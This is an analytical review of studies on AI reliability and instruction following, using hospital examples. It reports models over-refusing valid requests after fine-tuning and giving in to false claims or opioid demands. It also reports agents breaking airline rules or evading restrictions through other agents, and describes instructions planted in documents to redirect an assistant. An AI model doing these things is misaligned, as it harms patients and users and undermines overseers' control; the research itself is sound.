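Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Correct abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps accuracy most. Giving one of the reasoning models a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or declined. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes inventing the missing fact. *Answering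 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to use it to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* found more benefit from instruction tuning than the *Nature* study did. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and on people's preferences mostly improved accuracy and abstention, although abstention got worse for questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, then reduced abstention. The two studies may differ partly because *AbstentionBench* credits responses that express doubt or explain what is missing, so a base model's rambling output probably scores poorly.

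The finding about reasoning rests on only two pairs of models, plus the last stage of Tülu's training. A small language model marked the responses, and its marks agreed with people's on 88% of a sample. A standing instruction that described when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them decline many more answerable questions. A hospital could adopt such an instruction immediately, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

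### Wrong answers and refusals in 2026

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the testing company Artificial Analysis that asks models difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Unlike most tests' scores, its main score is designed not to reward guessing. It is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

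Artificial Analysis (2025) reports that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Claude Fable 5.2 leading the current version, which drops questions that had become too easy, with a score of 67. The model gets 79% of the questions right, which together with its score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or partly answers the remaining 9%. More than half of its failures are therefore still wrong answers.

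Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but less cautious. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the share of its non-correct responses that were wrong rose from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Wrong answers therefore increased from about 22.0 to 23.8 per 100 questions, which offset the 1.8 additional correct answers and left the model's score unchanged.

Other developers' models have instead become less likely to give wrong answers when they should decline. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the test soon after launch, but that 88% of its responses that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than, for example, refusals to answer. On the current version of the test, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%. The questions have changed since then, but probably not enough to explain such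 a large drop. Models can evidently become much more capable without answering questions they should decline, so the trend in the *Nature* study was not inevitable.

However, a low rate does not show that a model knows a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that, among models with downloadable weights, larger ones tend to get more of the questions right. Yet the third-lowest rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

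Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a cautious model has Gemini 4's rate of 4% but knows only half of the answers, a figure chosen for illustration. On 100 questions, it gives 50 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses one point, it scores 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer loses nine points, the cautious model scores 50 − 18 = 32 and Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 108 = −29, so a hospital that chose the model at the top of the leaderboard could easily choose the wrong one.

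These questions all have answers, so the test measures whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge, not whether it notices that a question lacks necessary information, such as where the tourist in the triage example had bought her tablets. *AbstentionBench* tests that second ability, but its published results are for models from 2025 and earlier.

### Predicting failure from measured abilities

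A model that answers wrongly instead of declining to answer is less dangerous if people can predict when it will fail. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures on individual questions. The team included several researchers from the 2024 *Nature* study.

The researchers wrote 18 sets of grading rules, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each set grades a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its grades agreed closely with those of five people. They then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability for each kind of demand is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

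The scales help explain why scores on similar tests can differ so much. One small reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It got 90.5% of the questions right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand about level 2, but 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH, whose problems reach levels 4 and 5. Another benchmark, meant to test medical calculation, turned out to depend heavily on finding the relevant details in the text.

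To predict failures, the researchers trained a simple program on each model's past results. The program takes a new question's 18 grades and a measure of how easily the answer can be guessed, and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. Its discrimination is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average accuracy as the probability for every question.

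| Questions | Discrimination | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The grades therefore seem to capture something about the questions that carries over to new tasks better than their wording does.

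Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a hospital sends the 20 most doubtful answers to a doctor. Sending 20 answers at random would catch about 4 of the 20 errors. With a discrimination of 0.84 the hospital would catch about 11, and with 0.75 about 9, assuming that the predictions for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. At 0.75, 11 of the 80 answers that no doctor saw would still be wrong, which is a useful reduction but still far above the error rates that safety standards allow.

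In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) also reported that discrimination on new benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They think this is partly because the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions to show where strong models fail. Today's models are stronger still, so developers would need new, harder questions before they could use the method on them.

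When the researchers measured difficulty on many scales, success fell smoothly as demands rose. The 2024 study used a single measure of difficulty for each task set, such as the number of letters in an anagram. Some of the puzzling failures on "easy" questions in that study may have been on questions that were hard in a way this measure missed.

### From test questions to jobs

A program can grade the demands of an exam question from its text, but most jobs aren't written out in full. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) therefore combined ability profiles of six Google and OpenAI models with a survey of 410 employees in six kinds of work.

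The ability profiles came from 19,535 benchmark questions, which two language models had graded for their demands. In the statistical model behind the profiles, a system is more likely to succeed the further its abilities exceed a question's demands, and its weakest ability gets extra weight. Each employee chose five important activities from their job and, for each, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. The researchers then used these points to calculate a weighted average of each AI model's abilities, which served as its suitability score.

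All six models were strong on factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak on causal reasoning and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for all 18 activities, mainly because it was better at planning and at integrating information, which most activities require.

Prunty and colleagues tested the calculation on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, and the estimated suitability scores ranked them in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.91). But the simulation used the same assumptions as the method, so the test shows only that the method works if those assumptions hold. Nobody has yet compared the scores with how well the models do the jobs.

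The scores are also not probabilities of success, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. Suppose an activity depends equally on two abilities. One model has levels of 9 and 1, and another has 3 and 3. The method takes a geometric mean, so both score 3 (√(9 × 1) = √(3 × 3) = 3). If the activity requires at least level 2 in both abilities, the first model will fail and the second may succeed. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend the scores for deciding which uses to pilot, but say that the scores can't replace the pilot.

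## Experiments with complex, mistaken and conflicting instructions

Most of the questions in those experiments were single requests, but people at work give longer and messier ones. A hospital may give its assistant 20 rules for writing a discharge letter. A nurse may ask for something based on a mistake, and a document the assistant reads may contain instructions that contradict the hospital's. A model that follows instructions better should write better discharge letters, but it could also do harm by following a request that is wrong or comes from the wrong source.

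### Many requirements at once

If the assistant meets each of the 20 rules 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all 20 in 67% of letters (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). To get 99% of letters entirely right, it would have to meet each rule about 99.95% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If the same 2% of letters broke every rule, the other 98% would be perfect. If no letter broke more than one rule, only 60% would be perfect.

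Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how strongly failures on different requirements are related. Vasileva gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on one letter, and used a conventional program to check each requirement. On a scale where 0 means two failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide, the average pair scored 0.07. The main exceptions were requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentence numbers.

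With eight requirements, the models met each one 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had independently met each requirement at that rate, they would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time, so most of the complete successes probably came from a few strong models. The strongest, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% success rate at seven requirements, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

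Models failed to meet some kinds of requirement much more often than others. They always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only requirement, but did so only 40% of the time across the whole test. They avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time. Unlike avoiding a word, meeting a paragraph limit requires the model to count and keep track of the whole text.

Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. They handled only one or two more requirements when they could check and revise their work, or when they had five attempts. Five attempts also help only if there is a way to identify the good one.

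### Thousands of keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used a much simpler type of instruction so that they could test many more at once. In their test, IFScale, models write a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500.

The two best models, both reasoning models, were almost perfect on lists of up to about 150 words and then declined. Others declined steadily, or sharply from the start. Most errors were omitted words rather than variants such as "accountable" for "accountability". With 150 to 200 words, models omitted words near the end of the list most often, so developers might benefit from putting the most important rules first. This advantage faded with more than 300 words, because models then omitted words throughout the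 list.

Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, ran the test again for a May 2026 blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three older models did about as well as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half on lists of 2,000.

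Some failures were new. A safety filter blocked many of Claude Opus 4.7's answers because of particular words on the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway with a polite explanation, and a user would discover this only by reading to the end.

GPT-5.5 can handle 5,000 keywords but struggles with seven of Vasileva's requirements, partly because the tests are scored differently. A report with 99% of 5,000 keywords still lacks 50 of them and would fail a test that required them all. The keywords are also largely independent of each other, so a model can more or less work through the list. Writing a discharge letter takes both abilities, since the letter must mention every allergy and also fit on one page. Arize's results are encouraging about the allergies but provide little evidence about the page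 limit.

A hospital might use another language model to check its letters automatically. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found that this kind of checking can badly overstate compliance. On tasks with five instructions, a conventional program counted 57% of responses as following them all, while GPT-4o counted 82%. With more instructions, the figures were 21% and 66%. A newer model would presumably judge better, but a conventional program is again the safer check where one is possible.

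Harada and colleagues also found that the decline is fairly predictable. A simple statistical model used results from tasks with up to nine instructions to predict the success rate with ten, with an average error of about three percentage points. A developer could therefore estimate how much an extra rule will lower the success rate, at least if it resembles the rules already tested.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

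Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a request to write a note telling people that Tylenol has new side effects and that they should take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, the painkiller that many countries call paracetamol, so anyone who followed this advice would keep taking the same drug.

In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues gave five models 50 requests of this kind. Earlier tests showed that all five could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to spot the mistake. The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, one saying that the model could refuse and one asking it to recall how the two names were related.

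| Model | Rejected without hints | Rejected with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |

The fifth model, Llama 3 8B, complied with 94% of the requests at first. With both hints, it refused most of them, usually without giving the right reason.

Part of this improvement would be hard to reproduce in a hospital because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the hint about drug names works only if someone knows in advance which fact the user has got wrong. A developer can always give a model general permission to refuse, but with that permission alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rejected only 62% and 64% of the requests, and the Llama models hardly improved.

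Fine-tuning, here further training on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals, worked better. GPT-4o-mini rejected 12% of 100 illogical requests about a separate set of cancer drugs before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards. Llama 3 8B's rejection rate rose from 30% to 99%. Both models also improved on questions about singers, writers and places, so they had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

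The fine-tuned models also refused valid requests more often. GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20, and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals, but that seems too generous. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are illogical and the 20 valid requests were typical. GPT-4o-mini would then stop about nine more false notes than before fine-tuning, but refuse almost 250 of the 990 valid requests. Twenty requests are too few to establish the refusal rate, but a hospital would want to know it before using such a model.

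Researchers seldom measure this kind of error in medicine, according to *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, a study of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It cites a test in which one model declined 102 of 250 image-based neurosurgery questions while another attempted them all.

### False claims and persistent patients

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Tests published in 2026 mostly use newer models, but they also use different requests, so they aren't exact replications.

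Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five models with downloadable weights. In each trial, the user made a false medical claim. The models endorsed the claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the original question. When the user made it after the model had answered correctly, the model abandoned its answer 7.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14% for a model based on DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also marked all the answers, including its own, which is a weakness in the design, but its marks on a sample agreed closely with human raters' marks.

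Models changed correct answers more often for users who claimed to be physicians (9.0%) than for laypeople (5.1%). Deferring to physicians is usually sensible, because they are usually right about medicine, but it makes the model less useful as a check on a physician who is wrong. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced reversals only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so a lack of information doesn't explain many of them.

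*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models under greater pressure. One language model played a patient who spent ten rounds demanding a brain scan, antibiotics or opioids that medical guidelines advised against. Another played the doctor, with those guidelines in its instructions. The researchers tested 19 models as the doctor, in 1,425 conversations. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time, including two that never did. Six gave in more than half the time, including at least one that always did.

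The AI doctors agreed to scans in 44% of conversations and to opioids in 27%, perhaps because opioids are more obviously dangerous. Neither a model's size nor its age consistently predicted whether it would give in. Few real patients would keep demanding a scan for ten rounds, so the rates in a clinic would probably be lower. But models differ so much that a hospital would have to test the one it plans to use.

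### Whose instructions count

The doctors in these simulations had instructions from two parties, because the developer told them to follow the guidelines and the patient told them not to. Developers usually handle such conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a common ranking:

1. system instructions, which the company running the assistant writes
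2. the user's instructions
3. text that comes back from tools, such as web pages and documents

When two of these conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Companies can then set limits that users can't remove, and users can have the assistant read a document without giving the document's author control over the assistant.

To test whether a model follows a higher-ranking instruction when a lower-ranking one contradicts it, researchers run each task twice, once with only the higher-ranking instruction and once with both. If the model does well with the single instruction but badly with both, the task's difficulty doesn't explain the failure.

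*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared how eight models handled conflicts between system and user instructions about things like formatting and style. Some models followed the system, some tended to follow the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to system instructions.

The researchers also studied the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, which usually followed the user's instructions over the system's. They could predict from this activity which instruction the model would follow, and altering the activity raised its compliance with system instructions from 13% to 53%. This suggests that developers could make models follow the ranking more reliably, although the result covers one small model and four kinds of conflict. It is also unclear whether conflicts over safety work the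 same way as conflicts over formatting.

Documents also often contain instructions that an assistant should read but not obey. If a referral letter ends "please arrange a scan", the request is meant for the doctor who receives it, and an assistant summarising the letter should report the request, not book the scan. But instruction tuning rewards a model for following instructions, and the model can carry this habit over to text that it should treat only as information. People can exploit this by planting instructions in material that they expect a model to read.

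*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests how models handle conflicting instructions, both in single answers and in simulations of agents using tools. It reports that robustness varies across leading models and depends on whether a user's instructions conflict with the system's or a document's instructions conflict with the user's. A hospital therefore can't assume that an assistant that resists pressure from patients will also resist instructions planted in documents.

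### Evidence that newer models resist better

Other tests also suggest that newer models are better at recognising bad requests. BullshitBench asks questions that sound technical but make no sense. Arena describes results for more than 80 models, judged by three language models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when new Claude models began to challenge it more than 70% of the time.

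The scores may partly reflect models' style of response. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* argues that the test heavily rewards a clear refusal to engage, so a model that notices the nonsense but tries to answer the nearest sensible question could lose points. But in a hospital, a clear objection is probably the better response, because a busy nurse could easily miss that the model had politely reinterpreted her question.

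Models from some companies, but not all, have similarly improved at refusing deliberately harmful requests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them.

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* tested six chatbots with requests for false health information. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refused every direct request, while Copilot, Meta AI and Grok complied with 47% to 63% of them. When the researchers presented the requests as fiction, ChatGPT and Claude still refused them all, but Gemini complied with 93%. Gemini was not a weak model at the time, so reliable refusal seems to depend on how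 a company trains its models as well as on how capable they are.

These tests reward refusing or objecting, so they don't show whether a model missing a fact it needs would ask for it or answer anyway, as many models did in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

No list of instructions covers every situation, so developers also have to decide what a model should do in the situations left out. OpenAI sets out its approach in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't apply.

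The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists some of the additions, including advice on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants.

The Spec warns against taking instructions only literally, because a model that does so is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The Spec says the model should instead raise what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user. If somebody asks it to send an angry email, it can suggest waiting, but it shouldn't withhold the email just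 because it predicts the person will regret it.

The reorganisation changed less than it appears to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The firmest prohibitions and the basic ranking of instructions are the same. Users can explicitly override the principles ranked below the firm rules, and the defaults ranked below those give way when the context suggests something else. One formerly firm rule, on controlling and reporting the side effects of an action, can now be overridden by users.

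OpenAI also wants its models to ask for clarification when they need it, and not to get around a restriction by acting indirectly or through another agent, as some agents have done in real incidents. Only tests can show how far the models meet these expectations.

### Rules and judgement

The usual objection to relying on judgement is that it is harder to predict than a rule. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has a rule to tell patients to finish their antibiotics. One patient writes that her lips have swollen since she started the tablets. This may be an allergic reaction, so telling her to finish them could kill her, and a model with good judgement would tell her to get help at once. Another patient writes that he feels fine and hates taking tablets. A model that is free to depart from the rule might also decide that he would be happier if he stopped.

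A model that uses judgement makes fewer errors than one that always applies a rule only if it avoids more of the rule's errors than it adds. Suppose the rule is right for 990 of 1,000 messages and wrong for 10. A model that always applies it makes 10 errors. A model that uses judgement might handle seven of the 10 exceptions correctly but wrongly depart from the rule in 0.5% of the other messages, or about five, for a total of eight errors. If it wrongly departed from the rule in more than about 0.7% of those messages, it would do worse than the model that always applies the rule.

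It also matters how predictable the errors are, not just how many there are. If the hospital knows that the rule fails for allergic reactions, it can send every message that mentions swelling to a pharmacist and prevent most of the 10 errors. It can't filter out the five wrong departures this way, because they could occur in any conversation. But the hospital can only filter out exceptions it has thought of, and judgement is most valuable for the ones it hasn't.

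Good examples could make a model's judgement easier to predict. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what should happen in difficult cases. A hospital could learn little from such examples about how an assistant would treat the two patients.

However, rules are less predictable than they look. Vasileva's results show that models often break some of their rules when there are many, and rules can also conflict. Part of the study gave models contradictory requirements, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". All 15 models tended to include the word, although nobody had told them which requirement mattered more. Even a long rulebook therefore leaves some decisions to the model. But the models decided consistently in this simple case, which suggests that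 developers could identify some of these preferences by testing.

A hospital can combine the two approaches by using ordinary software to enforce a few firm limits, as in the triage example, and leaving other decisions to the model. OpenAI's firm rules serve a similar purpose, but the company relies mainly on training its models to follow them, which makes violations less likely without ruling them out.

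## Repeated-run measurements of AI agents

An assistant that follows a hospital's rules in 90% of conversations might break them every time with a few kinds of patient, or at random with any patient. Its average score is the same either way, so researchers run each task several times to see how the failures are distributed.

### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks eight times. Agent A always succeeds on the same 90 tasks and always fails on the other 10. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, regardless of the task or its earlier results. Agent A succeeds all eight times on 90% of the tasks, and Agent B on about 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

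Which agent is more useful depends on whether anyone can check a result before it takes effect. A programmer with a good automatic test would prefer B, because at least one of eight attempts at a task will almost certainly pass, whereas A fails 10 of the tasks every time. An agent that changes prescriptions or transfers money often gets only one attempt. Both agents then fail one time in ten, but A's operator can find out which tasks not to give it.

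Outcome consistency measures this difference. For each task, evaluators calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. The average over all tasks is 1 for A and (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 for B. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

With only a few runs, the formula's scores are a little too high. With five runs per task, B would average about 0.71, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

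### Twelve metrics on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to simulated customers, and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

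Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its next word, to zero where they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the company's servers are. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats and tool names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to search the records for rules the agent had broken.

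| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread of cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy |
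| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and tools ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
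| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Severity | 1 − average severity of the tasks with a broken rule |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score can hide them too. They calculate it by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one 1. An agent therefore scores 0.99 whether it commits minor violations in 4% of tasks or serious ones in 1%.

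Comparing consistency scores also requires checking which formula was used. *Methodology*, a page on the team's website, gives a different formula, under which a task scores 0 unless all its runs agree. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.59 under it.

### What the repeated runs showed

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structured customer-service tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

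Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of text and computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs can vary more.

The formula may explain part of that result. A small model that always fails a task scores 1 on it, while a large model that succeeds half the time scores 0, even though the large model is more useful. Low consistency would be more worrying on tasks that a model usually gets right.

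Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the same instruction was worded differently. This matters for an airline, which can standardise its own software but can't control how customers word their requests.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An operator of a model with good calibration but poor discrimination can estimate fairly well how many errors to expect, but has little idea which answers to check.

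The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 conversations. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in any of them could still have a severe violation rate of about 2%. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because the runs repeat the same tasks.

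Rabanser and colleagues compared the 26 verified tasks with the full set of 50 and found that nearly every agent looked more predictable and safer on the verified ones. If the official answer is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Earlier tests with faulty answers may therefore have understated how well models judge their own answers. Consistency, however, did not reliably improve when the faulty tasks were removed.

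The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They used a language model to judge violations and tested only one software setup per benchmark, and another setup might produce a different profile. Running agents at a temperature of zero may overstate the consistency that users would get from an agent tuned for accuracy. According to *Key Findings*, the team's online summary, the same agent's scores varied substantially between the two benchmarks, so a hospital can't learn much from either one about how an agent would perform on its own tasks. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra.

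### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured as models become more capable, because capability guarantees reliability only when a model is perfectly accurate. They expect models to stay well short of perfect accuracy on realistic benchmarks, since researchers keep writing harder ones as models improve.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because even accuracy well below 100% limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Similarly, an agent with 90% accuracy could succeed in all eight of eight runs on between 43% and 90% of tasks, but at 99% accuracy the range narrows to between 92% and 99%.

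The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that reports its true average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 if it is right 50% of the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time, even though it is no better at identifying which answers are wrong. The metrics are therefore less independent of accuracy than the paper says. This makes the small overall gain more surprising, since greater accuracy alone should have raised part of the score.

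However, a 99% success rate with one wording guarantees nothing about the rate with another, and it doesn't show where the remaining errors are. A hospital that sends 10,000 discharge letters a year at 99% accuracy will send 100 bad ones. If all the errors are in letters about transplant patients, a pharmacist can check those letters, but if they could be in any letter, somebody has to check all 10,000 or accept the errors. A 99% success rate may well be enough to justify using a system for ordinary office work, but it isn't enough for high-stakes use.

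A second objection is that reliability isn't always desirable, since an agent that helps people brainstorm should produce different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and add that training a model to be consistent may discourage the exploration that leads it to new strategies. They recommend that users drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose.

### Systematic and random errors

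Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula from statistics to separate errors that a model makes every time from errors that come and go:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when we average all of a model's answers to a question, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. For a yes-or-no question, we can count yes as 1 and no as 0. If the right answer is yes and a model answers yes in 60% of runs, its average answer is 0.6. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its total error is 0.40.

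The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Here it is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 60%. A model that always answers no has an error-incoherence of zero because its error is entirely systematic. Agent A scores 0% and agent B scores 90%. Hägele and colleagues mostly split the error using logarithms of probabilities, but they got similar results with squared errors.

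The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about risky behaviour by AI systems.

The clearest result was that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were harder to predict. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

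Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of the smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as the smaller models' errors, though that trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence is a share of error, so it can rise while every kind of error falls or while a model is learning. The trend on hard questions is therefore not evidence that larger models are less reliable. On a yes-or-no question, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so it rises from 0% to 50% when a model goes from never being right to being right half the time. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 50% to 90%, its outcome consistency rises from 0 to 0.64, which looks like an improvement, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, which looks like a decline.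 The two studies' findings about larger models therefore don't confirm each other, even though both papers describe larger models as sometimes less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments give limited support for this, because nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer that matched what the developers wanted. The researchers expect systematic errors to dominate when developers specify the training objective badly.

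The distinction between bias and variance helps in choosing a remedy. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. A hospital could therefore reduce a model's random errors by asking it the same question several times and averaging the answers, but this would not correct a mistake like the one about the smallest chromosome. Averaging is also impossible for actions an agent has already taken, such as sending payments.

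### Time horizons

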